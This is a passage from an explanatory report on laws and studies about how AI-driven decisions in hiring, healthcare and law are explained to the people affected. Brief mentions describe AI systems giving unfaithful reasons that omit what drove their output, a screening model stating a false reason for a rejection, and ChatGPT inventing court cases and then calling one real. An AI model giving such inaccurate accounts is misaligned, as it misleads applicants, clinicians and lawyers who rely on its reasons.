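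This standard exists because, under Article 22, people must be able to give their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without knowing what it was based on. The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible substitute isn't enough. If the gap had lowered the score but C told D it was leadership experience, C would not have met the standard, however clear its letter was.

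A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority. The court or authority then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

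The ruling doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful, and it doesn't help much if nobody in the supply chain knows why the score was low. It also clearly applies only to decisions under Article 22. An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having recruiters glance at each score before clicking "reject", although SCHUFA suggests that a court would look at how much the decision actually depended on the score.

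### Colorado splits the duties

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas that include employment, lending, housing and insurance. It covers software whose output materially influences a decision, even if a person makes that decision, so a recruiter's click wouldn't take D's case outside the law.

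The developer of such software must give deployers:

- its intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, to the extent known;
- its known limitations;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information they reasonably need for their own notices;
- notice of material updates.

The deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the software. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to explain how to get more information about the software and the data. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

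This gives D a company to write to and C a legal claim to information from B. But C has to provide the details about the software only to the extent that B supplied them, and the law may not cover A at all. A component supplier counts as a developer only if the component is meant or marketed for use in such decisions, and not if another company builds it into the product without the supplier's actual knowledge. A general-purpose model will often fall outside that definition.

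In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law published more detailed draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). A "midstream developer" like B would have to obtain what documentation it reasonably could from its suppliers and make it available to its customers. The draft's example is an application built on other companies' language models. But the rule covers only documentation that the Act requires, so if A isn't a developer under the Act, B may have nothing to pass on.

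The draft would require more detail in the letter than the Act does. The deployer would have to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason was a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The letter would also have to identify anything the software inferred about the person, for example if an applicant was rejected because of assumptions about socioeconomic status drawn from work history and location. Under the draft, developers "should" also, where appropriate, give deployers instructions for finding the main factors behind an individual output. C lacks this help under the EU AI Act.

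Colorado had asked for comments on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a vendor's tool, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026). The state's Attorney General scheduled a revised draft for September (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), and the department has since adopted final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that these extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. Companies should follow the final wording, since details of the August draft may have changed.

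Colorado also leaves more to companies' own judgment about trade secrets than the EU does. A company may withhold them without an authority examining them first, as long as it tells the other party that it has done so. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, so D couldn't sue C merely for sending a bad explanation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed.

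Other states put more of the duty on the company that uses the software. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people ask a business how automated technology reached a significant decision about them. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about certain uses of AI in hiring.

### Applicants against hiring software

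Two American lawsuits target the supplier instead of the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

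That case concerns discrimination, and neither ruling established that the software discriminated or that Workday owed anyone an explanation. But if a supplier can be an employer's agent for rejecting people, the supplier will find it harder to argue that the reasons are not its responsibility.

Two applicants filed the other lawsuit in a California court in January 2026 against Eightfold, which makes software that rates candidates. They argue that its ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the court agrees, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before using it to reject them, and applicants could dispute mistakes. The CFPB had taken a similar view of some algorithmic hiring scores in a 2024 circular, which it also withdrew in May 2025.

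Even if the argument succeeds, it may not help D. The Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A vendor that gathers information from outside the application fits this description more easily than B, which scores only what D sent to C. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that somebody refused credit over their rental history already has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. D's rights could likewise depend on whether C read about the employment gap in D's CV or bought the information.

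### Scorer, decision-maker or both

| Law | Who explains to the person | What the supplier contributes | Main weakness for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | The lender | The score and its key factors | They don't cover hiring, except where an employer uses a consumer report |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The controller, which may be the scorer | The explanation itself, if the scorer is the controller | B may be only a processor |
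| Colorado's 2026 Act | The deployer | Documents and the information needed for notices | A may owe nothing |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The deployer | No express duty to help explain one decision | No practical effect yet |

US lending shows that a duty on the decision-maker can work even when another company calculates the score. But credit scoring has advantages that hiring lacks. Scorecards have a limited number of factors, a few large companies supply most of the scores, and the reasons come with the score as standard. The tool C bought has no fixed set of factors to limit the reasons it can write.

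If the scorer has the duty to give reasons, they come from the company that can examine the model. SCHUFA shows why this matters when the lender doesn't know how the score was produced. But the scorer can explain only the score. It may not know that C's cut-off is 60, or that C would have hired someone with a lower score through a referral.

Both companies should therefore have duties, as in Colorado, but different ones. If B and C each had to send D a full explanation, D could receive two different reasons and have no way of knowing which was right. B's duty should be to give C the means to find and check the reasons, and C's should be to explain them to D.

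### Two letters to D

Suppose C follows that approach. It scores D's application ten times as D wrote it, ten times with the employment dates moved to close the gap, and ten times with experience of leading a team added. C moves the dates instead of inventing a job to fill the gap because two extra years of work might raise the score for a different reason. The average scores are 41, 66 and 43, respectively. The left-hand column below forms an honest letter when read from top to bottom.

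| Sentence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| "We have rejected your application for the team leader post." | C |
| "Screening software from B scored it 41 out of 100. We reject every application below 60, and our recruiter did not assess yours separately." | B's tool produced the score; C set the cut-off and asked the recruiter |
| "The main reason for the low score was the two-year gap in your work history." | C, from its test |
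| "When we closed the gap and scored your application again, it averaged 66. When we added experience of leading a team instead, it averaged 43." | C, using B's product |
| "B trained the software on earlier recruiters' decisions, and they tended to mark down gaps." | B, after examining the old verdicts |
| "The model that B started from, made by A, also marked down gaps in B's tests, but less often." | B, with A's permission to name it |
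| "We do not know whether you would have got the job without the gap, because we have not compared you with the other applicants." | C |
| "If you reply within 30 days, a recruiter who has not seen the score will read your application. You can also correct any mistakes in it." | C |

The letter contains no formula or model weights, so trade secrecy is a poor reason not to send it. If B refused to examine its old data, C could replace the fifth and sixth sentences with "We do not know why the software marks down gaps".

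The misleading version is shorter and sounds more like a normal rejection.

| Sentence | Who supplied it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our recruitment team carefully considered your application." | C | The recruiter looked only at the score |
| "We use software only to support our recruiters' decisions." | B's sales material, repeated by C | C rejects everyone below 60 |
| "Unfortunately, you have limited experience of leading a team." | The tuned model wrote it; B displayed it; C copied it | More experience would barely have changed the score |
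| "The underlying model's explanations passed a faithfulness test." | A ran the test; B left out its date and version; C repeated B | The test came before B's fine-tuning |
| "We cannot tell you more because the scoring method is a trade secret." | B's contract, cited by C | C can describe the effect of the gap without revealing the method |

C's recruitment office might believe all of this except the first sentence, and it could have checked most of the rest in an afternoon. Under the GDPR, the last sentence wouldn't settle the matter, because a court or data protection authority would decide what D may see.

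C's lawyers will probably prefer the second letter. In the first, C admits that software effectively made the decision, which may breach Article 22, and that it penalises a gap that may reflect childcare or illness. But C's records will contain those facts whichever letter it sends, and the honest one gives C a chance to reconsider D's application before a court or regulator asks for the records.

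## What makers of medical software must tell clinicians

Medical software is supposed to give its reasons while a clinician can still disagree, whereas a lender gives them after it has refused somebody. Under American law, a program might not count as a medical device if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. In that case, its maker can sell it without involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

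### Explain the software or face the regulator

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, covers the four criteria that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
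3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

Only Criterion 4 concerns explanation, and a program that fails any of the other criteria is a device however well its maker explains it. Examples include programs that read X-rays and programs that advise patients instead of clinicians.

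Opaque software is still legal, but its maker has to comply with device law, which often means showing FDA evidence before the product goes on sale. In effect, the maker can show clinicians the basis for the software's recommendations or show the regulator evidence, which is sensible because someone competent can review the software either way. The weakness is that makers decide for themselves whether their software is a device, and FDA may never see software whose maker decides it isn't one. Criterion 4 also depends on what the maker intends, so a tool could meet it even if most clinicians accept the recommendations without reading the basis for them.

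### The four recommendations

FDA makes four recommendations for meeting Criterion 4. They aren't binding, and a maker can use another approach that lets clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. The table lists them alongside two of FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure and one that suggests follow-up after a mammogram.

| FDA's recommendation | Kidney tool, not a device | Mammogram tool, a device |
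|---|---|---|
| State the intended use, users and patients | Stated; the use is not time-critical | Stated; the use is not time-critical |
| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Identified, with data quality requirements | Clinicians can't tell what the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report |
| Describe in plain language the method, the data and the validation | Described, and the practice guidelines are named | 100,000 training cases from ten sites, but no details on whether the validation data was independent, or on ethnicity or breast density |
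| Show the relevant facts about this patient, including what is unknown | Shows how the patient matches the guidelines and flags missing data | Nothing on the key variables behind the recommendation |

The mammogram tool's maker discloses its purpose, its users, the size of its training set and a summary of its performance, which is more than many model cards include. The documentation is still inadequate, partly because a clinician can't tell which facts about their patient affected the tool's output.

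FDA says that neither complexity nor trade secrecy excuses a maker from describing the basis for its software's recommendations. The agency also warns against overloading the reader and advises makers to put the information that matters most for the decision first.

### Why 24 hours makes a difference

One of FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device.

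The two versions could have the same inputs, method and written explanation, and differ only in how long the clinician has to think. FDA believes that somebody making a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. An explanation therefore doesn't count if the clinician has no time to use it. The same reasoning would apply to a recruiter with thirty seconds for each application.

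The guidance sets no minimum number of hours. FDA accepts a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it treats as time-critical a tool that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure. Makers have to judge for themselves whether a prediction for next week is time-critical.

The cardiovascular tool can also become a device if it uses a new kind of input, such as FDA's example of genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. A clinician could read that the tool used such a variant and still be unable to judge whether it should have.

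FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated most software that produced a risk score for a specific disease as a medical device. The 2026 version excludes more of this software from that category, so the explanations its makers give clinicians now matter more.

### Can a tool built on a language model qualify?

Suppose a medical software firm fine-tunes A's model to read a patient's record and suggest treatments for depression. The guidance mentions AI among the methods a maker might describe, but none of its examples involves a language model, so the firm has to work out how the recommendations apply.

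Makers can easily state a tool's intended use, but identifying its inputs is harder than it looks. "The tool reads the whole record" is accurate but doesn't help a clinician see which parts of the record affected the output.

Describing the data and validation is a bigger problem. FDA wants clinicians to be able to assess whether the developers kept the validation data separate from the development data. The firm can describe its own fine-tuning data but not A's training data. If it tests the tool on published case reports, A may have already trained the model on them. The firm can avoid this overlap by testing on hospital records written after A finished training the model.

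For the last recommendation, the firm can design the software to find the relevant passages in treatment guidelines, quote them unaltered and show which facts in the record match them. This is safer than having the model write its own reasons, because in the experiments with planted hints such reasons often left out what changed the answer. FDA's example of a depression tool also supports this design. The tool fails because clinicians don't get the full reports of the studies behind its list of treatments and can't see which studies best match the patient.

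Whether this is enough depends on whether "the basis" of a recommendation means the evidence that supports it or whatever caused the software to produce it. A language model can meet the first standard by showing good sources, but it probably can't currently meet the second. The guidance supports both readings. The tools that pass base their recommendations mostly on guidelines and studies, but the mammogram tool fails partly because clinicians can't see the variables that "influenced" its recommendations.

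The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a clinician has to decide whether a treatment suits the patient, and a recommendation can be sound even if the model reached it in an odd way. D, by contrast, wants to know what caused the rejection.

Clinicians can't tell what a tool left out by checking its sources, though. In a letter to federal health officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Two language models suggested medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only when the case didn't state the patient's race. Every treatment on such a list could be supported by a real guideline, and the clinician would have no citation to check for the missing one. The firm could find this fault by testing the tool on pairs of records that differ only in the patient's race, as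 B does with employment gaps.

A tool built on a language model can probably meet Criterion 4, but printing the model's own reasons is not enough. The tool needs checkable sources and tests for omissions.

### What a device maker owes, including for parts it bought

If the tool is a device, the firm has labelling duties. Under US law, a device is "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular, and labelling can mislead by omitting material facts. This goes further than the securities rule in *Macquarie*, which covered half-truths but not pure omissions. If the firm knew that its tool often missed depression in older patients, leaving this off the label could be unlawful even if every sentence on the label was true.

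Labelling for prescription devices must give clinicians what they need to use the device safely, including its purposes, hazards and precautions. In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of devices that use AI also disclose that use and explain the device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations.

None of this gives clinicians a general right to know the reasons for a particular output. A device that FDA has reviewed may therefore be more opaque to its users than software that did not need review because it met Criterion 4. Clinicians who use such a device rely on FDA's judgement of the evidence instead of their own.

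The maker of the finished device is also responsible for the components it buys. Under FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, a maker that uses such software gives up control over its development but remains responsible for the device's continued safety and effectiveness. FDA's quality rules, which have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require makers to evaluate their suppliers and verify what they buy. Where applicable, the supplier must agree in writing to give notice before making significant changes. But the quality rules don't apply to companies that only make components, so A doesn't become subject to them just because a device maker uses its model.

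The firm is in the position Buick was in with its supplier's wheel, except that it can't inspect how A trained the model. FDA doesn't treat that as an excuse. The firm can test the finished tool and insist on a fixed version of the model. If A won't agree to a fixed version, the firm should probably use another supplier.

The firm should also tell clinicians what it couldn't find out. An honest entry on the label might read:

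> This tool uses version 3.2 of A's model. We do not know which medical texts A used to train it. We tested the finished tool on 2,000 patient records from four hospitals, all written after A released that version. We have not tested it on patients under 18.

### Two laws at once in Europe

A clear explanation doesn't exempt software from EU device law. The Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale, must assess devices in those classes. FDA's kidney tool would normally need this assessment in Europe, however well it displayed its guidelines.

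In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the AI Act fits with medical device law. A device that uses AI and needs assessment by a notified body is a high-risk AI system, so its manufacturer is also a provider under the AI Act. The manufacturer must comply with both laws but can combine the technical documentation and go through a single assessment.

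Device law already requires instructions covering the device's intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. The AI Act adds duties on interpreting the output and on human oversight. Article 25(4) also gives the manufacturer a legal right to information from A, which its American counterpart lacks.

The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and they may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If the European Parliament and Council agree, clinicians would depend mainly on existing device law for this information, unless the EU added equivalent requirements.

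Patients get much less information than clinicians. Annex III includes emergency triage systems but not most medical devices, so a patient whose doctor followed a diagnostic tool's advice usually has no right under Article 86 to learn what part the tool played.

### Thirty-one facts about every predictive tool

The US government also had a more direct way to make software companies explain themselves. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

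Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining it. Officials call this information a "model card". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions had to be in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. The vendor of the certified software had to fill in the card only for tools it supplied.

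The item on funding addresses a problem that has already occurred. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, which made medical record software, agreed to pay $145 million after taking money from an opioid company to design alerts that influenced how doctors treated pain. A vendor that takes bribes might also lie about its funding on the model card, but there would then be a written record of the false statement.

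None of the 31 items explains why a tool gave one patient a particular score. The card describes the product, so it could not have fulfilled FDA's fourth recommendation.

ONC proposed abolishing the cards on 29 December 2025, when the requirement was less than a year old, and released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the agency had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but cut 14. It still removed the cards. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the certification programme will no longer require developers to display the attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools.

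ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text for the Federal Register, makes most of the rule effective 60 days after its publication on 28 October. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December 2026 as the date for the model cards.

### Do labels that nobody reads protect anybody?

The California Department of Justice's letter, sent in February 2026 to oppose the proposal, sets out ONC's four reasons:

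- Most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the cards, and no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies in healthcare did not have to provide cards, so oversight was inconsistent.
- Removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that algorithm safety falls under FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning the cards.

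The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are a weak argument against the cards in particular. They cover the whole rule, and they are the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

ONC is probably right that few clinicians open a model card during a shift. Some opposing commenters replied that the cards are mainly meant for the hospital teams that buy software, govern its use and investigate accidents, rather than for clinicians. The rule's original purpose supports them. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from an association of health information professionals, describes the attributes as a way for organisations to evaluate whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, which a hospital does before it starts using the tool.

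Neither side has good evidence about how often anyone read the cards. ONC's failure to find readers proves little, especially after less than a year, because a committee that studied a card before a purchase would leave no public trace. California's evidence doesn't show that people read the cards, since the state began questioning hospitals in August 2022, before the cards existed. Many hospitals said that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the tools worked. Those answers show a need for the information, but not that anyone used it once they had it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but people can easily say that in a survey without ever reading a card.

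Even so, the opponents have the better argument, because a label can be useful even if clinicians don't read it at the bedside. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis tool on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the vendor had reported at least 0.76. A nurse couldn't have discovered this during a shift, but a team with the vendor's figure could test the tool against it. Authorities can also hold companies to their written claims. California's letter cites a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.

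California suggested revising the cards instead of abolishing them. ONC could have dropped the requirement to display the attributes to clinicians and required vendors to give hospitals the same information in a document. That would have addressed ONC's complaint about bedside use and kept the information available to the people most likely to need it.

### Who has to ask now

FDA can fill only part of the gap, because software that meets Criterion 4 isn't a device. Makers of such software still have a reason to disclose much of what was on the card, because a product that stops giving clinicians the basis for its recommendations risks becoming an unauthorised device. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the discrimination rule is then the only federal minimum left for these tools. But FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and they don't cover some tools at all.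 For example, the University of California San Francisco found bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. Criterion 4 doesn't apply to such a tool because it makes no medical recommendation.

The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Vendors had to state in the model card whether a tool used specific demographic data. After 28 December, hospitals must still comply with the rule, but vendors no longer have to supply the information hospitals need to do so.

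Hospitals will therefore have to ask for the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require all 31 attributes at purchase and with every model update. For a tool built on a language model, they should also ask which foundation model and version it uses, whether the vendor has tested if the tool's written reasons leave anything out, and whether the hospital may run its own tests. A large hospital with an AI committee can probably get this. A small clinic may not know what to ask for, and hundreds of hospitals sending separate questionnaires will cost vendors and buyers more than one standard card did. The Coalition for Health AI has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, so smaller buyers at least have a form to copy.

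Hospitals also need to monitor how a tool performs after they install it, since the certification rules will no longer require developers to do so. For example, a Medicare pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and its vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they overturned about 58% of the cases the AI hadn't approved (22 out of every 38). The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A hospital can calculate the same rate for its own tools if it logs each recommendation and the clinician's decision, and if its contract stops the vendor from deleting the originals, as Nabla deleted its recordings.

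## What end users can fairly be asked to check

Many AI products carry a warning such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information". This leaves the checking to end users, some of whom are far better equipped for it than others. A lawyer with a database of cases can check more than a recruiter at C, who can check much more than a passenger asking an airline's chatbot about fares.

### Four conditions for a duty to check

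A duty to check an AI system's output is fair only if the user has:

- **evidence**, meaning access to the material that would show whether the output is right;
- **competence** to judge that material;
- **time** to do so before acting;
- **power to overrule** the output without being punished for it.

To check an AI's output, end users need expertise, evidence to check it against, and time, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The clinicians using Nabla's tool were experts, but they couldn't compare a transcript with a recording that Nabla had erased. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover much of this for high-risk systems, but neither sets a minimum time for review.

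| User | Evidence | Competence | Time | Power to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using a chatbot | The answer, and perhaps links to sources | Varies; often little | Their own | Can ignore the answer, but can't change the company's decision |
| Recruiter at C | The application, score and written reasons | Can judge applicants, but not the model | Whatever C allows | Only what C allows |
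| Doctor or lawyer | The patient's record or the case law, but rarely the model | Years of training | Depends on workload | Usually full authority over the decision |

On this test, a company can ask the public to open a link before relying on an important answer, but not to find out whether the linked page is out of date. It can ask more of the recruiter, though even a careful recruiter can check only some statements. Suppose D's application does show little experience of leading a team, as the tool says. The recruiter reads it, confirms this, and rejects D. The reason is still a false explanation of the score, and nobody could discover that by reading the application. C therefore shouldn't ask recruiters to vouch for the tool's reasons unless it gives them a way to edit an application and rescore it.

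### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Companies often add written reasons to help users spot mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time, and half also saw the model's reasons.

The reasons made people follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They didn't help people reject wrong advice. People did so 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Decisions improved overall because the system was usually right, so agreeing with it more often produced more right answers. With a worse system, agreeing more often could make decisions worse.

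Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. This extra detail made them less likely to reject wrong advice: they rejected 35.8% of it, down from 41.9%. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. B could create the same false confidence by displaying separate "skills" and "experience" ratings that both come from one model.

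More encouragingly, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations did not clearly increase misplaced trust in an AI system. In the study, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with a system that gave the wrong verdict on half of them. Participants could use its verdict or ask for more research, and could open two evidence documents with a click. They accepted wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict, and 32.1% with an account of why the system was uncertain. None of these differences was statistically significant.

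The explanations did reduce checking, though. Some 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Even these lower rates are high compared with earlier studies, in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Participants probably checked more here because the evidence was next to the answer and they had up to five minutes for each claim.

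The format of an explanation and the reader's experience with AI also affect whether people notice that a suggestion is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then switch. Written explanations misled people without experience of AI into trusting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced people. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did, at 59.0%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI system was wrong.

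The evidence therefore doesn't support removing explanations, but it does count against treating them as a safeguard. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance and adding explanations didn't improve it more. Explanations seem most useful when readers can compare them with independent evidence, as Warren's participants could.

### Experts follow wrong advice too

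Training helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
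|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the images, the training and the authority to disagree, yet even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The product was imaginary and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. But the result fits a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses much less accurate than they were without AI.

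The four conditions make it fair to ask for a check, but they don't guarantee the check works. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes users record their own judgement before they see the system's. C could hide the score until the recruiter has rated the application. Mishra and colleagues report that this approach reduces overreliance but takes more effort, so C would have to give recruiters more time.

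### Two minutes and twenty-four seconds

Suppose C gives a recruiter 200 applications a day. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, so without any breaks each application gets

480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes.

In that time, the recruiter has to read the application, form a view, compare it with the score and the reasons, and record a decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one recruiter can do 48 a day, and C needs more than four recruiters for 200 applications. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, so a recruiter in a hurry will probably accept the score.

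C could instead have the recruiter review only the applications that score below 60. If 80 of the 200 do, each gets six minutes. Some applicants with undeserved high scores would get through, but C would meet them at interview, whereas nobody would look again at D. C can't honestly allow 2.4 minutes per application while telling applicants that a recruiter carefully reviews every decision. The FDA applies similar reasoning to urgent decisions under Criterion 4.

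### What happened when clinicians reviewed Medicare requests

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, is running an AI approval pilot called WISeR in six states. Since January 2026, doctors there have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and a clinician must review every denial.

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Texas approvals rose from 62% to 84% after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the state's vendor.

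These figures came from the Washington Post, although Nonalgorithmic presents them alongside records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing Medicare's administrators. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cited them in March, before the agency had released any records. EFF's September account of the first release has no equivalent figure for Texas. The figures are based on what officials told reporters, and the lawsuit has not clearly confirmed them.

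The figures also don't prove that physicians overruled the AI 22 times in every 100. The software may have passed some unapproved requests to a person without recommending a denial. HIT Consultant reports that the AI from Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, can approve requests but not deny them, and sends the rest to a clinician. In *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, published by Think Global Health, Humata's chief executive says the system approves 88% of requests immediately. In Texas, some doctors may also have supplied missing paperwork between the first answer and the final one. The figures do show that human review mattered, because many patients would have gone without approval if the first answer had been final.

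Reviewing only the unapproved requests also makes the work more manageable. At the Texas rate, a physician would review 76 of 200 requests, with just over six minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

The EFF records are more informative about the power to overrule. Vendors keep their payment for a denial unless the patient wins on appeal. Medicare says it protects patients by tying payment to quality scores, but EFF found that a low score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A physician employed by a vendor may have full formal authority and still know that each reversal costs the employer money. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

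The doctor who requested the treatment also needs evidence. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters in which Medicare confronted four of the six vendors. Medicare told Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington state, that providers had complained about blank or incomplete decision letters. A doctor who receives a blank letter can't tell whether the vendor missed a scan, misread a rule or had a good reason for the denial. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that patients and doctors rarely appeal denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, but that 67% of the denials they do appeal are reversed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the rate would be lower if they appealed every denial.

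### Why lawyers must check every citation

Lawyers meet all four conditions more fully than most users. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

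Lawyers had a duty to check what they file before AI existed. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. In 2024, the American Bar Association applied its professional rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer can't hand professional judgement over to the software. Managers at law firms are also expected to set policies and train their staff.

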